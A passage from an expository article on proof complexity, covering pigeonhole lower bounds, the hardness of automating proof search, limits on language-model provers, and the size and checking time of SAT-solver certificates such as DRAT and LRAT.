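Haken's theorem and Buss's theorem together show that the pigeonhole formulas have Hilbert-style proofs of polynomial size, but that every resolution refutation of them has exponential length. Alasdair Urquhart had already proved an exponential gap between the two systems with different formulas. Hilbert-style systems simulate resolution, so there is no such gap in the other direction.

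The short proof is also quick to check. If it names the premises of each step, the checker does not have to search for them. The checker needs no built-in arithmetic either, because the proof spells out every addition and comparison. The proof is shorter than a resolution proof because its lines are more expressive, not because the checker does more work. Finding the right formulas to write down is the part that takes ingenuity.

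DRAT proofs leave more to the checker, because they list clauses without the resolution steps that justify them. Grosof and colleagues also constructed their own proof, which has 2,456,527 clauses for 100 holes, less than a tenth as many as Cook's. Verifying many of its clauses requires a chain of inferences whose length is proportional to n. For 71 holes, their formula for the proof's length gives about 873,000 clauses, and the checker drat-trim took more than ten minutes to verify them.

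### How deep the formulas must be

Buss's proof uses formulas in which "and" and "or" alternate many times. The depth of a formula is the number of these alternations, give or take one or two depending on the convention. Clauses have small constant depth, while the formulas in Buss's proof have depth proportional to log n. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1988 that if we limit depth to any fixed constant, the size of the shortest proofs of the pigeonhole principle grows faster than any polynomial in n.

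Pitassi, Beame and Impagliazzo (1993), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for the Pigeonhole Principle*, raised this to an exponential bound, as Krajíček, Pudlák and Woods did independently. Like the simplified proof of Haken's theorem, their argument assigns some pigeons to holes so that a smaller pigeonhole problem remains, and it chooses the assignment at random. With high probability, every "or" of short "ands" at the bottom of a formula can then be rewritten as an "and" of short "ors". These "ands" merge with the layer above, so the depth drops by one. After enough rounds, every formula is an "or" of short "ands", and a separate argument shows that no small proof can consist of such formulas. The rewriting does not preserve a formula's exact meaning, but it only needs to be right on most critical assignments, the ones that fill every hole and leave out one pigeon.

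That bound becomes trivial once the depth reaches about log log n, which left a large gap below the log n depth of Buss's proof. *On small-depth Frege proofs for PHP* (Håstad, 2024) closed most of it. Håstad places the pigeons on the white squares of a chessboard with an odd number of squares per side and white corners. Each pigeon must fly to an adjacent black square, and no two may choose the same one. This is impossible because the board has one more white square than black squares (13 and 12 on a 5 × 5 board). Each pigeon has at most four choices, but as with the sparse formula for resolution, a lower bound for this restricted version also applies to the full principle.

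*The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) gives a simplified form of the bound, in which proofs of depth d for n holes have size at least exp(c × n^(1/(4d − 2))) for some constant c > 0, up to depth of order log n/log log n. Proofs of depth log log n therefore cannot have polynomial size, which answers a question that had been open for over thirty years. Håstad notes that proofs of size exponential in n^(C/d) exist for some constant C, so the bound has the right form and only the constant in the exponent is uncertain.

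Doubling the number of pigeons allows shorter proofs in systems of constant depth. Pitassi and colleagues credit Paris, Wilkie and Woods with constant-depth proofs of quasi-polynomial size (n raised to some power of log n) for 2n pigeons and n holes. Resolution proofs of these formulas must still be exponentially long. According to *Lower Bounds for Bit Pigeonhole Principles in Bounded-Depth Resolution over Parities* (2025), Paris, Wilkie and Woods used their result to prove in a weak system of arithmetic that there are arbitrarily large primes.

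Nobody has published a superpolynomial lower bound for Hilbert-style systems with no depth limit on any family of tautologies. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) describes these systems as resistant to all known lower-bound techniques, and *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (Akbar Tabatabai, 2026) lists the question as a major open problem.

It is also unknown whether extension variables make Hilbert-style systems more powerful. With them, a line can in effect be a circuit, which computes an intermediate result once and uses it many times, whereas a formula has to repeat the whole expression at each use. Buss considers it natural to conjecture that eliminating extension variables can make proofs exponentially longer, but his theorem rules out the pigeonhole principle as an example. Confirming the conjecture would require formulas that have short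 proofs with extension variables but only long proofs without them, and this would establish the missing lower bound for Hilbert-style systems.

### Lemmas in first-order logic

Abbreviations and lemmas can save far more in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". Suppose we know D(0) and know that D(x) implies D(s(x)) for every x. Let g₁(x) be s(s(x)), let g₂(x) be g₁(g₁(x)), and so on. To prove D(g₃₀(0)), we prove the lemma that D(x) implies D(g₁(x)) for every x. Using it twice gives the same lemma for g₂, and so on up to g₃₀. Applying the thirtieth lemma to D(0) gives D(g₃₀(0)). A proof without lemmas has to apply the original implication 2³⁰ times, more than a billion.

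Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that lemmas are never strictly necessary. In his system, a proof uses a lemma through a rule called "cut", and a procedure called cut elimination turns any proof into one without cuts. In propositional logic, this makes proofs at most exponentially longer. In first-order logic, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of statements that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow as fast as a tower of exponentials. The first five towers of 2s are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and a number with 19,729 digits.

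### Stronger axioms

New axioms can also shorten proofs of statements that the old axioms already prove. Kurt Gödel noted this in 1936 for a sequence of systems of arithmetic. First-order arithmetic deals with numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Ketland (2005) explains in *Some more curious inferences* that Gödel's result holds for any computable function g, however fast it grows. For infinitely many statements, the shortest proof in one system is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the shortest proof in the next system up.

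Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a short argument for a similar result. Let S be a consistent system of arithmetic and A a statement that S cannot prove. Adding A as an axiom gives "A or B" a short proof for every statement B. Suppose there were a computable function g such that whenever S alone proves "A or B", it has a proof of length at most g(l), where l is the length of the short proof. A computer could then decide whether S proves "A or B" by checking every candidate up to that length. But S proves "A or B" exactly when S with the extra axiom "not A" proves B, and no algorithm can decide that for every B. So for any such g, there is some B for which S proves "A or B", but every such proof in S is longer than g(l).

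Akbar Tabatabai uses a similar device to obtain exponential gaps between propositional logics, including some that restrict how often a proof may use an assumption. He takes formulas A that are hard for a weaker logic and a formula T that only the stronger logic can prove. The stronger logic proves "A or T" by proving T. In the weaker logic, a short proof of "A or T" would yield a fairly short proof of A or of T, and neither exists. The method does not work for classical logic, because classical logic proves "p or not p" without proving either p or "not p".

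### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 George Boolos gave a concrete example of how much a stronger logic can save. His inference has five premises, all in first-order logic, where 1 is a constant and s can be read as "the next number":

1. For all n, f(n, 1) = s(1).
2. For all x, f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))).
3. For all n and x, f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)).
4. D(1).
5. For all x, if D(x) then D(s(x)).

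The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 abbreviates s(s(s(s(1)))). On the positive integers, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s. So f(4, 3) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

In first-order logic, the obvious proof starts from D(1) and applies premise 5 until it reaches f(5, 5). As Ketland explains, the proof also has to reduce the term f(5, 5) to a string of s's of that length. Boolos estimated that every derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is too many for anyone to write down.

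Second-order logic also allows statements about sets. Its comprehension principle asserts that for every formula there is a set of exactly the things that satisfy it. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains s(x). Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then needs only a few steps:

1. By premises 1 and 2, the set of y for which f(1, y) is in N is inductive. So f(1, y) is in N for every y in N.
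2. Suppose that f(n, y) is in N for every y in N. By premises 1 and 3, the set of y for which f(s(n), y) is in N is also inductive, so the same holds for s(n).
3. The set of n for which f(n, y) is in N for every y in N is therefore inductive. It contains 5, so f(5, 5) is in N.
4. By premises 4 and 5, the things that satisfy D form an inductive set. This set contains all of N, so D(f(5, 5)) holds.

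Ketland notes that the full second-order proof fits on less than a page. *Boolos Curious Inference*, a formalization in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, divides it into fourteen lemmas, each of which Isabelle verifies quickly. Finding the proof automatically is harder, but *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that several programs found it once people had supplied two suitable definitions.

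### The price of stronger axioms

Extension variables and lemmas add no assumptions. Anyone who doubts a proof that uses them could in principle write out the abbreviations or eliminate the lemmas, even if the result would be too long to store. A stronger axiom requires the reader to believe more. A checker can confirm that a proof follows from the comprehension principle, but not that the sets the principle asserts actually exist. If an axiom makes a system inconsistent, every statement has a proof, and checking the steps will not reveal the inconsistency.

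Sometimes a separate theorem limits the risk. Ketland's example is ACA₀, which adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. ACA₀ proves no new statements about numbers alone, but some of its proofs of such statements are vastly shorter than those in Peano arithmetic. Someone who accepts the theorem that ACA₀ adds no new arithmetic can trust its arithmetical conclusions without believing that the sets exist.

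Ketland thinks this kind of reply does not help nominalists, who deny that numbers and sets exist. One of his examples is the pigeonhole argument that if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two share a house. He estimates that a first-order proof mentioning only people and houses would probably have more than 10⁸ symbols, whereas a proof that uses numbers, sets and functions takes a few lines. Nominalists presumably accept the conclusion, but on Ketland's view they have no acceptable reason to, because the only feasible proof assumes objects they reject.

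## Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

In a letter to John von Neumann, Gödel (1956) asked how long a machine needs to decide whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols. No algorithm can decide whether a formula has a proof of any length, but a machine can search for a proof of n symbols by checking every string of that length. This always works but takes far too long, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100.

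Let φ(n) be the number of steps that the best possible machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n, in the hardest case. Gödel stated without proof that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and asked whether it might grow no faster than n or n². If so, he wrote, a machine could do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. The mathematician would choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would be pointless.

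Gödel thought that such a machine might well exist. He knew of no better lower bound, and shortcuts for other finite problems saved just as much work. For example, the law of quadratic reciprocity lets us tell whether a number is a square modulo a prime without trying all the candidates. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that the letter came to light around 1989 and can be read as the first formulation of the P versus NP question.

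### Proofs of at most n symbols

In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved Gödel's lower bound and showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

The input is a formula and a number n written in unary, as a row of n marks. This makes the input at least as long as a proof of at most n symbols, so such a proof is short evidence for a "yes", and the problem is in NP. This argument would fail if n were written in decimal, because "1,000,000" has only seven digits but allows a proof of a million symbols.

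To show that the problem is NP-hard for first-order logic, we translate satisfiability into it. Let F be a CNF with variables v₁ to vₘ, and let P be a property that objects may or may not have. Replace each vᵢ in F by "xᵢ has P", and consider this sentence:

- If a has P and b does not, then there are objects x₁, …, xₘ that make F true.

If some assignment satisfies F, the sentence has a short proof, which picks a for each true variable and b for each false one and then proves each clause in turn. If no assignment satisfies F, then no objects make F true, because any that did would give a satisfying assignment. The sentence is then false wherever a has P and b does not, so it has no proof of any length. If we set n to a suitable polynomial in the length of F, a machine that decides whether the sentence has a proof of at most n symbols therefore also decides whether F is satisfiable.

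This argument does not carry over to propositional logic, which has no existential quantifiers, but Buss proved that the problem is NP-complete there too. *The Proof Analysis Problem* notes that in 1997 Iwama proved the same for the length of resolution refutations.

If a machine as fast as Gödel hoped for existed, P would therefore equal NP. The converse does not hold, because P = NP guarantees only a polynomial running time, and a machine that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be too slow to replace mathematicians.

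### Automatability

NP-completeness concerns an exact limit on length, but most people who want a proof would accept one several times longer than necessary. Automatability allows for this because it only requires the search time to be polynomial in the combined size of the formula and its shortest proof. The search algorithm gets more time when the shortest proof is long, so long proofs alone do not prevent a system from being automatable. The truth-table system is trivially automatable because filling in the table takes about as long as writing it down.

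*Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) credits Beame and Pitassi with an algorithm for tree-like resolution. A tree-like refutation of size s ends by combining "x" and "not x" for some variable x. The part that derives "x" refutes the formula with x set to false, and the part that derives "not x" refutes it with x set to true. Together the two parts have fewer than s clauses, so one has fewer than s/2.

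Since x and the smaller part are not known in advance, the algorithm tries both values of each of the n variables and searches for a refutation of size at most s/2. Once an attempt succeeds, it keeps that variable and searches under the other value with the limit s. This search must succeed too, because fixing a variable never makes a refutation longer. Each halving of the limit multiplies the number of recursive calls by about n², and the limit halves at most log₂ s times, which gives about n^(2 log₂ s) calls.

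This bound is quasipolynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of s. For 1,000 variables and a shortest refutation of about 1,000 clauses, it comes to 10⁶⁰ calls. That is far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ rows of a truth table, but still too many to carry out. The bound depends on the length of the shortest tree-like refutation, which can be exponentially longer than one that reuses lines.

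For general resolution, we can search by width. For w = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm derives every clause it can with at most w literals, until it reaches the empty clause. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million clauses of width at most 3, but 1.9 × 10¹⁶ of width at most 10. The search takes time at most n^(cw) for some constant c. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson showed that a formula with a short refutation also has a fairly narrow one, so if a formula with three literals per clause has a refutation of length s, the search takes at most n^(c√(n log s)) steps. This is faster than a truth table for large n, but far from polynomial, and the narrow refutation it finds may be much longer than the shortest one.

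### Why automating resolution is NP-hard

Atserias and Müller proved that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. Their proof translates a CNF F into another CNF, REF(F, s), which is satisfiable exactly when F has a resolution refutation of s lines. The variables of REF(F, s) specify the literals in each line of the refutation, whether the line comes from a clause of F or from a resolution step, and which earlier lines and which variable that step uses. The clauses of REF(F, s) require every line to be correct and the last line to be the empty clause.

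Suppose F is satisfiable. Then F has no refutation, so REF(F, s) is contradictory, and a satisfying assignment for F leads to a short proof of this. The first line of a supposed refutation comes from a clause of F, so it contains a literal that the assignment makes true. Resolution steps preserve truth, so every later line must also contain a true literal, which contradicts the last line being empty. Pavel Pudlák showed in 2003 that resolution can carry out this argument in polynomially many steps.

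If F is unsatisfiable, it has a refutation, but the shortest one may have about 2ⁿ⁺¹ lines. Refuting REF(F, s) means proving that no refutation of F is as short as s lines, and resolution cannot do this efficiently. We can fill in any small number of the s lines by copying lines from the exponentially long refutation, without violating any clause of REF(F, s). So every refutation of REF(F, s) needs a clause that mentions many of the s lines. A random assignment to some of the variables then turns this lower bound on width into one on length, much as in the proof for the pigeonhole formulas.

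Atserias and Müller could prove the length bound only for a harder version of the formula, which has extra variables that switch individual lines on and off. When s = 13n², the shortest refutation of this version has polynomial length if F is satisfiable, and more than 2^(2n/5) clauses if F is unsatisfiable and n is large enough.

An algorithm that automated resolution could tell these cases apart. We would run it on the new formula for as many steps as it could need if F were satisfiable. F would be satisfiable if the algorithm found a refutation in that time, and unsatisfiable otherwise. This would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Resolution therefore cannot be automated if P ≠ NP. The assumption is necessary, because P = NP would make every proof system automatable.

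*The Proof Analysis Problem* shows that finding these short refutations amounts to solving F. If F is satisfiable and s is at least n³, a polynomial-time algorithm can extract a satisfying assignment from any short refutation of REF(F, s). *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* adds that at least one clause in the refutation is enough by itself to recover the assignment, so a computer can examine all the clauses in parallel.

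### Hilbert-style systems and cryptography

For Hilbert-style systems, the evidence against automatability comes from cryptography. Let f be an encryption function that gives different outputs for different messages, and suppose a proof system has a short proof of this fact. Someone who intercepts y = f(x) and wants to know the first bit of x can write a formula expressing "f(z) = y and the first bit of z is 1" and run the automating algorithm on it.

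If the first bit of x is 1, the formula is satisfiable and has no refutation. If the bit is 0, the formula has a short refutation, which we get by substituting the message x into the proof that f never gives two messages the same output. The eavesdropper can't write this refutation down without knowing x, but its existence guarantees that the algorithm finds some refutation quickly. The eavesdropper can therefore recover the whole message by repeating this for each bit.

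Krajíček and Pudlák used an argument of this kind to show that an algorithm automating Hilbert-style systems with extension variables would break the RSA cryptosystem. In *On interpolation and automatization for Frege systems* (2000), Bonet, Pitassi and Raz extended the result to a weaker system called TC⁰-Frege, whose formulas have constant depth but may contain conditions such as "at least k of these are true". They proved that if factoring Blum integers is hard, neither TC⁰-Frege nor any system that simulates it is automatable. Blum integers are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Ordinary Hilbert-style systems simulate TC⁰-Frege, so the theorem covers them too. Pitassi and four co-authors later extended the result to constant-depth systems without such conditions, under a stronger assumption about factoring or about the Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

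A quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently with Shor's algorithm, so these results left open whether a quantum computer could automate the systems. In *Quantum Automating TC0-Frege Is LWE-Hard*, Arteche, Carenini and Gray (2024) replace factoring with "learning with errors", the problem of recovering a secret vector from its product with a public matrix plus random noise. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on this problem being hard. They prove that a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for automating TC⁰-Frege would yield one for solving learning with errors. Grover's quantum search speeds up trial and error, but only from N steps to about √N.

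Nobody has proved that automating Hilbert-style systems is NP-hard, with or without extension variables. *The Proof Analysis Problem* shows that the approach of Atserias and Müller fails for systems with extension variables, because these systems have short proofs of Haken's theorem that the pigeonhole formula (PHP) has no short resolution refutation. Any CNF F can be combined with PHP on separate variables to form "F or PHP". If F is satisfiable, the combination has no refutation. If F is unsatisfiable, a short resolution refutation of the combination would yield a short one of PHP, which Haken's theorem rules out. These systems can therefore prove that the combination has no short resolution refutation without determining whether F is satisfiable, so a short proof that a formula is hard for resolution no longer shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

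*The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* extends this obstacle to constant-depth systems, with translations that take quasipolynomial rather than polynomial time. It notes that NP-hardness remains open for these systems when the inputs are CNFs.

### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

| Proof system | Shortest proof of the pigeonhole principle | Search time with n variables and a shortest proof of size s | What a polynomial-time search would imply |
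|---|---|---|---|
| Truth tables | exponential | about s | nothing, since one exists |
| Tree-like resolution | exponential | about n^(2 log₂ s) | a fast algorithm for a circuit problem that researchers consider hard |
| Resolution | exponential | n^(c√(n log s)) for three-literal clauses | P = NP |
| Hilbert-style | polynomial | no quasipolynomial method known | small circuits that factor Blum integers |
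| Hilbert-style with extension variables | polynomial | no quasipolynomial method known | a way to break RSA |

In general, the systems with the shortest proofs have the weakest guarantees for search. A stronger system allows more formulas as intermediate lines, and it may not be clear from the statement being proved which of them will help. But for a particular formula, searching in a stronger system may be faster. A search for resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas must take exponential time, whereas a search in a Hilbert-style system might find a proof of polynomial length, though it is not guaranteed to.

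The theorems also leave open a weaker property. A system is weakly automatable if some automatable system simulates it. If resolution were weakly automatable, a program could search in a different system and always find a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest resolution refutation. Arteche and colleagues call the weak automatability of systems such as resolution one of the major open problems in the field. For Hilbert-style systems, the cryptographic arguments rule out even weak automatability if their assumptions hold. This conclusion is stronger than that of the NP-hardness results, but it also requires stronger assumptions, because P ≠ NP could be true even if every known cryptosystem were breakable.

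### What a SAT solver has to guess

SAT solvers have the same problem in practice. DPLL, the older method, chooses a variable, gives it a value and simplifies the formula. When a clause has one literal left, the solver makes that literal true. When a clause becomes empty, the solver backtracks and tries the other value. Beame shows that failed DPLL searches correspond to tree-like resolution refutations, with one resolution step for each choice of variable.

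Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. Take the clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y), and suppose the solver first sets x to true. The third clause then forces y to be true, which violates the fourth. The solver backtracks, but it also resolves the third and fourth clauses and stores the result, "not x". The learned clause saves no work here, but in a large formula it can prevent the same mistake in thousands of other branches. The solver also restarts from time to time, dropping its current assignment but keeping the clauses it has learned.

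According to *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011), any CDCL run on an unsatisfiable formula with n variables yields a resolution refutation at most n times as long as the run, however the solver chooses variables, learns clauses or restarts. Lower bounds for resolution therefore apply to all such solvers. Conversely, *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023) recounts that two groups independently proved that whenever a formula has a short resolution refutation, a CDCL solver that makes the right choices can produce one that is at most polynomially longer.

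Finding a proof is hard because the solver has to make the right choices. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) points out that only the choice of the next variable has to be ideal, but the proof relies on an unrealistic oracle for that choice. Real solvers use a rule of thumb instead. A fixed order of variables is not enough to match resolution in general. The popular approach of preferring variables from recent conflicts is not enough either, unless the solver periodically erases its variable scores. If P ≠ NP, no efficient rule can always lead to a short refutation, because such a rule would automate resolution.

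*Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) shows that solvers that restart often can match bounded-width resolution with random rather than ideal decisions. For formulas with narrow refutations, this gives them roughly the same guarantee as the search by width. Whether solvers need restarts to match general resolution is still open, according to *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) and the 2023 paper.

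### When a certificate is out of reach

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but that does not guarantee that we can certify everything a machine discovers. When a solver finds a formula satisfiable, the assignment it found is a certificate with one bit per variable. When the answer is "unsatisfiable", there may be no short certificate in the format that the checker accepts. For example, a program that recognizes pigeonhole formulas by their shape can give the right answer immediately, but these formulas have no short resolution refutations. If NP ≠ coNP, every proof system has tautologies with no short proofs. Interactive proofs can avoid the need for a short certificate, but they require the checker to question the prover.

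First-order theories have this problem too, and we can prove it without any assumption about NP. Let T be a consistent theory of arithmetic, and let Con(n) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that every proof of Con(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some constant ε > 0. Buss (2021) sketches the argument in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Let G be a sentence stating that G has no proof in T below a certain length. G is true, since otherwise T would prove something false. T can derive G from Con(n) in relatively few symbols, so a very short proof of Con(n) would yield a proof of G below that length, contradicting G.

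Pudlák later improved the lower bound to a constant times n/log² n for a suitable version of arithmetic. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, Con(n) fits on one line. If we ignore the constant, its shortest proof in T has at least about 10⁹⁵ symbols. A stronger theory that proves T consistent has a short proof of the same statement, but then the reader must trust the stronger theory.

Sometimes a true statement has no proof of any length in a given theory. For any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a computer can recognize efficiently, *The Proof Analysis Problem* constructs a family of unsatisfiable CNFs that need exponentially long resolution refutations. The theory cannot prove even a quadratic lower bound on the length of those refutations. This applies to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if ZFC is consistent.

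A certificate may exist but take too long to check. A polynomial-time checker whose running time grows as the square of the proof's length can be far too slow for a long proof. Even a linear-time checker is too slow if the proof is long enough. For example, reading a truth table for 60 variables at a billion rows per second takes more than 36 years.

### Language models that search for proofs

A trained language model that searches for proofs is an algorithm, so the theorems on automatability apply to it. If P ≠ NP, no model can find a resolution refutation of every unsatisfiable formula in time polynomial in the length of its shortest refutation. Training a model selects a better algorithm but does not remove this limit. Randomly sampling many attempts probably does not either, because a randomized algorithm that automated resolution would give a fast randomized algorithm for satisfiability,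 which most researchers also think is impossible.

These theorems describe how the time grows in the worst case. They do not establish how a given model performs on formulas of a given size, how common hard formulas are, or whether the theorems that interest mathematicians are hard. The formulas in Atserias and Müller's reduction encode arbitrary satisfiability problems, and those in the cryptographic arguments encode intercepted messages. A model could prove most of the exercises in a textbook and still fail on nearly all of these formulas.

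Lower bounds on proof length are stricter than limits on search, because they apply to every search method. No model can write out a resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formula for 2,000 holes, because even the shortest one is too long. But a model can switch to Lean and prove the principle for every number of holes at once by induction.

Buss argues against Gödel's optimism from two premises. The first is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult, even for people and machines working together. The second is that some of this difficulty lies in deciding whether a statement has a proof of n symbols, with n not excessively large. It follows that no machine can reliably decide this in k·n or k·n² steps unless k is very large. The argument is valid, but much of the evidence for the first premise is that mathematics has been hard so far. The 17.4-million-line proof that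 Alpöge announced weakens that evidence if it is correct. It does not show that Gödel's machine exists, because that machine would also have to recognize when a statement has no proof of n symbols, and a language model that fails to find a proof may have missed a short one.

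## Certificates from SAT solvers: size against checking time

A satisfying assignment is its own certificate, but a SAT solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" has no such certificate and may be wrong. *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting* (2016) reports that even some of the best solvers have had bugs, including during competitions. A solver therefore has to support an "unsatisfiable" answer with a proof.

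A list of resolution steps would be easy to check, but Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) point out in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* that such lists are hard to get from modern solvers, which use some techniques that resolution cannot express. Most solvers instead record the clauses they add, in order, ending with the empty clause. This is easy for the solver, but the checker then has to work out why each clause is allowed.

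### Clauses without reasons

The basic check is reverse unit propagation (RUP). To check a new clause, the checker assumes that all of the clause's literals are false and then applies unit propagation, which makes a clause's remaining literal true whenever all its others are false. Propagation continues until nothing more follows or all the literals in some clause are false. In the latter case, the assumption contradicts the existing clauses, so the new clause follows from them.

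Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates this with the four clauses from the earlier resolution example:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof adds two more:

5. x. If x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true, and then clause 2 is false.
6. The empty clause. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and then clause 4 is false.

These two checks correspond to three resolution steps. A solver's learned clauses pass the check because the solver finds each one by propagating to a contradiction. In a large proof, one learned clause can correspond to a long chain of resolution steps.

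The DRAT format records only the clauses. If 1 stands for x and 0 marks the end of a clause, the whole proof is:

```
1 0
0
```

The checker has to search for the clauses that propagate, and a single step can take thousands of propagations. A well-written checker watches two literals in each clause and returns to that clause only when one of them becomes false. This avoids rereading the whole formula at every step, but it adds code, and searching still takes the most time.

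A DRAT file also records which clauses the solver deletes. Deletions need no check, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. They save the checker from storing and searching clauses that the solver no longer uses.

### Clauses with hints

The LRAT format numbers the clauses and adds hints. After each new clause, it lists the earlier clauses that propagate, in the order in which they do so:

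```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, "x", with hints 1 and 2. The second adds clause 6, the empty clause, with hints 5, 3 and 4. The checker visits the hinted clauses in order, and each must have exactly one literal left, except the last, which must have none. A wrong hint makes the checker reject the line, so nobody has to trust the program that wrote the hints.

The DRAT proof takes 6 bytes and the LRAT proof 24, counting spaces and line breaks. A DRAT checker may have to look at every current clause at every step, so its work can grow as the square of the number of steps. For RUP steps, an LRAT checker's work grows roughly with the total length of the clauses it visits.

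Checking a DRAT proof often takes longer than solving the formula, as Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) note in *Efficient Proof Checking with LRAT in CADICAL*. The 2016 SAT Competition allowed 5,000 seconds for solving and 20,000 for checking. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, Bright, Keita and Stevens (2025) used the solver CaDiCaL to list all pairs of Latin squares with certain properties. Their two hardest cases took 1.7 hours and 33 minutes to solve on average. The shortest DRAT proofs were 3.6 and 1.6 GiB, and checking took 3.2 hours and 54 minutes.

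Those proofs also contain clauses that the checker accepts without checking. Each time the solver found a solution, the program added a clause to block it so that the search would continue. Such a clause does not follow from the formula, so the proof marks it as a "trusted addition". The checker confirms only that no solutions remain once these clauses are added. Someone still has to confirm that each of the 26,224 blocking clauses excludes one genuine solution and nothing else.

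For several years, the usual way to get an LRAT proof was to have the solver write a DRAT proof and have another program, drat-trim, find the hints. This moved the search into a program that nobody had to trust. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down and use much more memory. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL*, showed how to write LRAT directly for every technique in CaDiCaL. The solver already has the clauses that led to each contradiction, so it can record them as it runs. On recent competition problems, this substantially reduced the total time for producing and checking proofs. Heule and Scheucher's *Happy Ending* (2024) describes CaDiCaL as still the only top-tier solver that can do this.

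*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) gives times for a 58.7 GB LRAT certificate of a bound in Ramsey theory. CaDiCaL took 294 minutes to solve the problem. The formally verified checker cake_lpr took 43 minutes to check the certificate, and the unverified lrat-check took 11. The certificate is about fifteen times as large as the longer Latin square proof, but cake_lpr checked it in less than a quarter of the time that proof took to check. The comparison is rough because the problems and machines differ.

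### Pythagorean triples and Schur number five

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. Its formula has one variable for each number, which is true if the number is in the first part, and two clauses for each triple. For 3, 4 and 5, the clauses are "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅".

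In cube-and-conquer, one program splits the problem into cases and a SAT solver refutes each one. Each case, or cube, fixes the values of some variables. The certificate consists of a refutation for every cube and a proof that the cubes cover all assignments. To prove coverage, we negate each cube, which gives a clause, and refute these clauses together. For example, the cubes "x" and "not x" become the clauses "not x" and "x", which contradict each other.

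Splitting the problem for n = 7,825 into a million cubes took 21,900 CPU hours and solving them took another 13,200, but with 800 processor cores the whole computation finished in about two days. The DRAT proofs totaled almost 200 TB, and checking them took about 16,000 CPU hours. This was longer than solving took, but less than half as long as splitting and solving combined.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run, which used GRIT, a predecessor of LRAT that allows only RUP steps. Adding hints increased the size of the proofs from 175 to 389 TB. Finding the hints took drat-trim 871 CPU days and up to 1.59 GB of memory. The checker that used them needed at most 67 MB.

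But that checker took 2,608 CPU days, compared with 508 for solving. Hints make fast checking possible, but the checker's code also has to be fast. This checker's code was generated from a proof of its correctness in the proof assistant Coq. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later wrote LRAT checkers in Coq and ACL2, another theorem prover, and ran them on a small part of the Pythagorean proof. The Coq version took 8 minutes and 25 seconds, while the ACL2 version took less than 9 seconds.

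Schur number five is the largest n for which we can color the numbers from 1 to n with five colors so that a, b and c never all have the same color when a + b = c. *Schur Number Five* (2017) shows that it is 160. The proof that no such coloring exists for n = 161 used about 10.3 million top-level cubes, which the program split into 65 billion. Splitting and solving took just over 14 CPU years, or less than three days on a cluster. The solver learned 11 trillion clauses, and the certificate is about two petabytes, ten times the size of the Pythagorean one. Verifying it with the ACL2 checker took about 35 CPU years.

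In both projects, a short C program (19 lines for the Pythagorean triples and about a dozen for Schur number five) produced the original formula. The certificates do not show that this program encoded the right problem. If it had encoded the wrong one, the checker would still have verified the refutation of the resulting formula.

### Making certificates smaller

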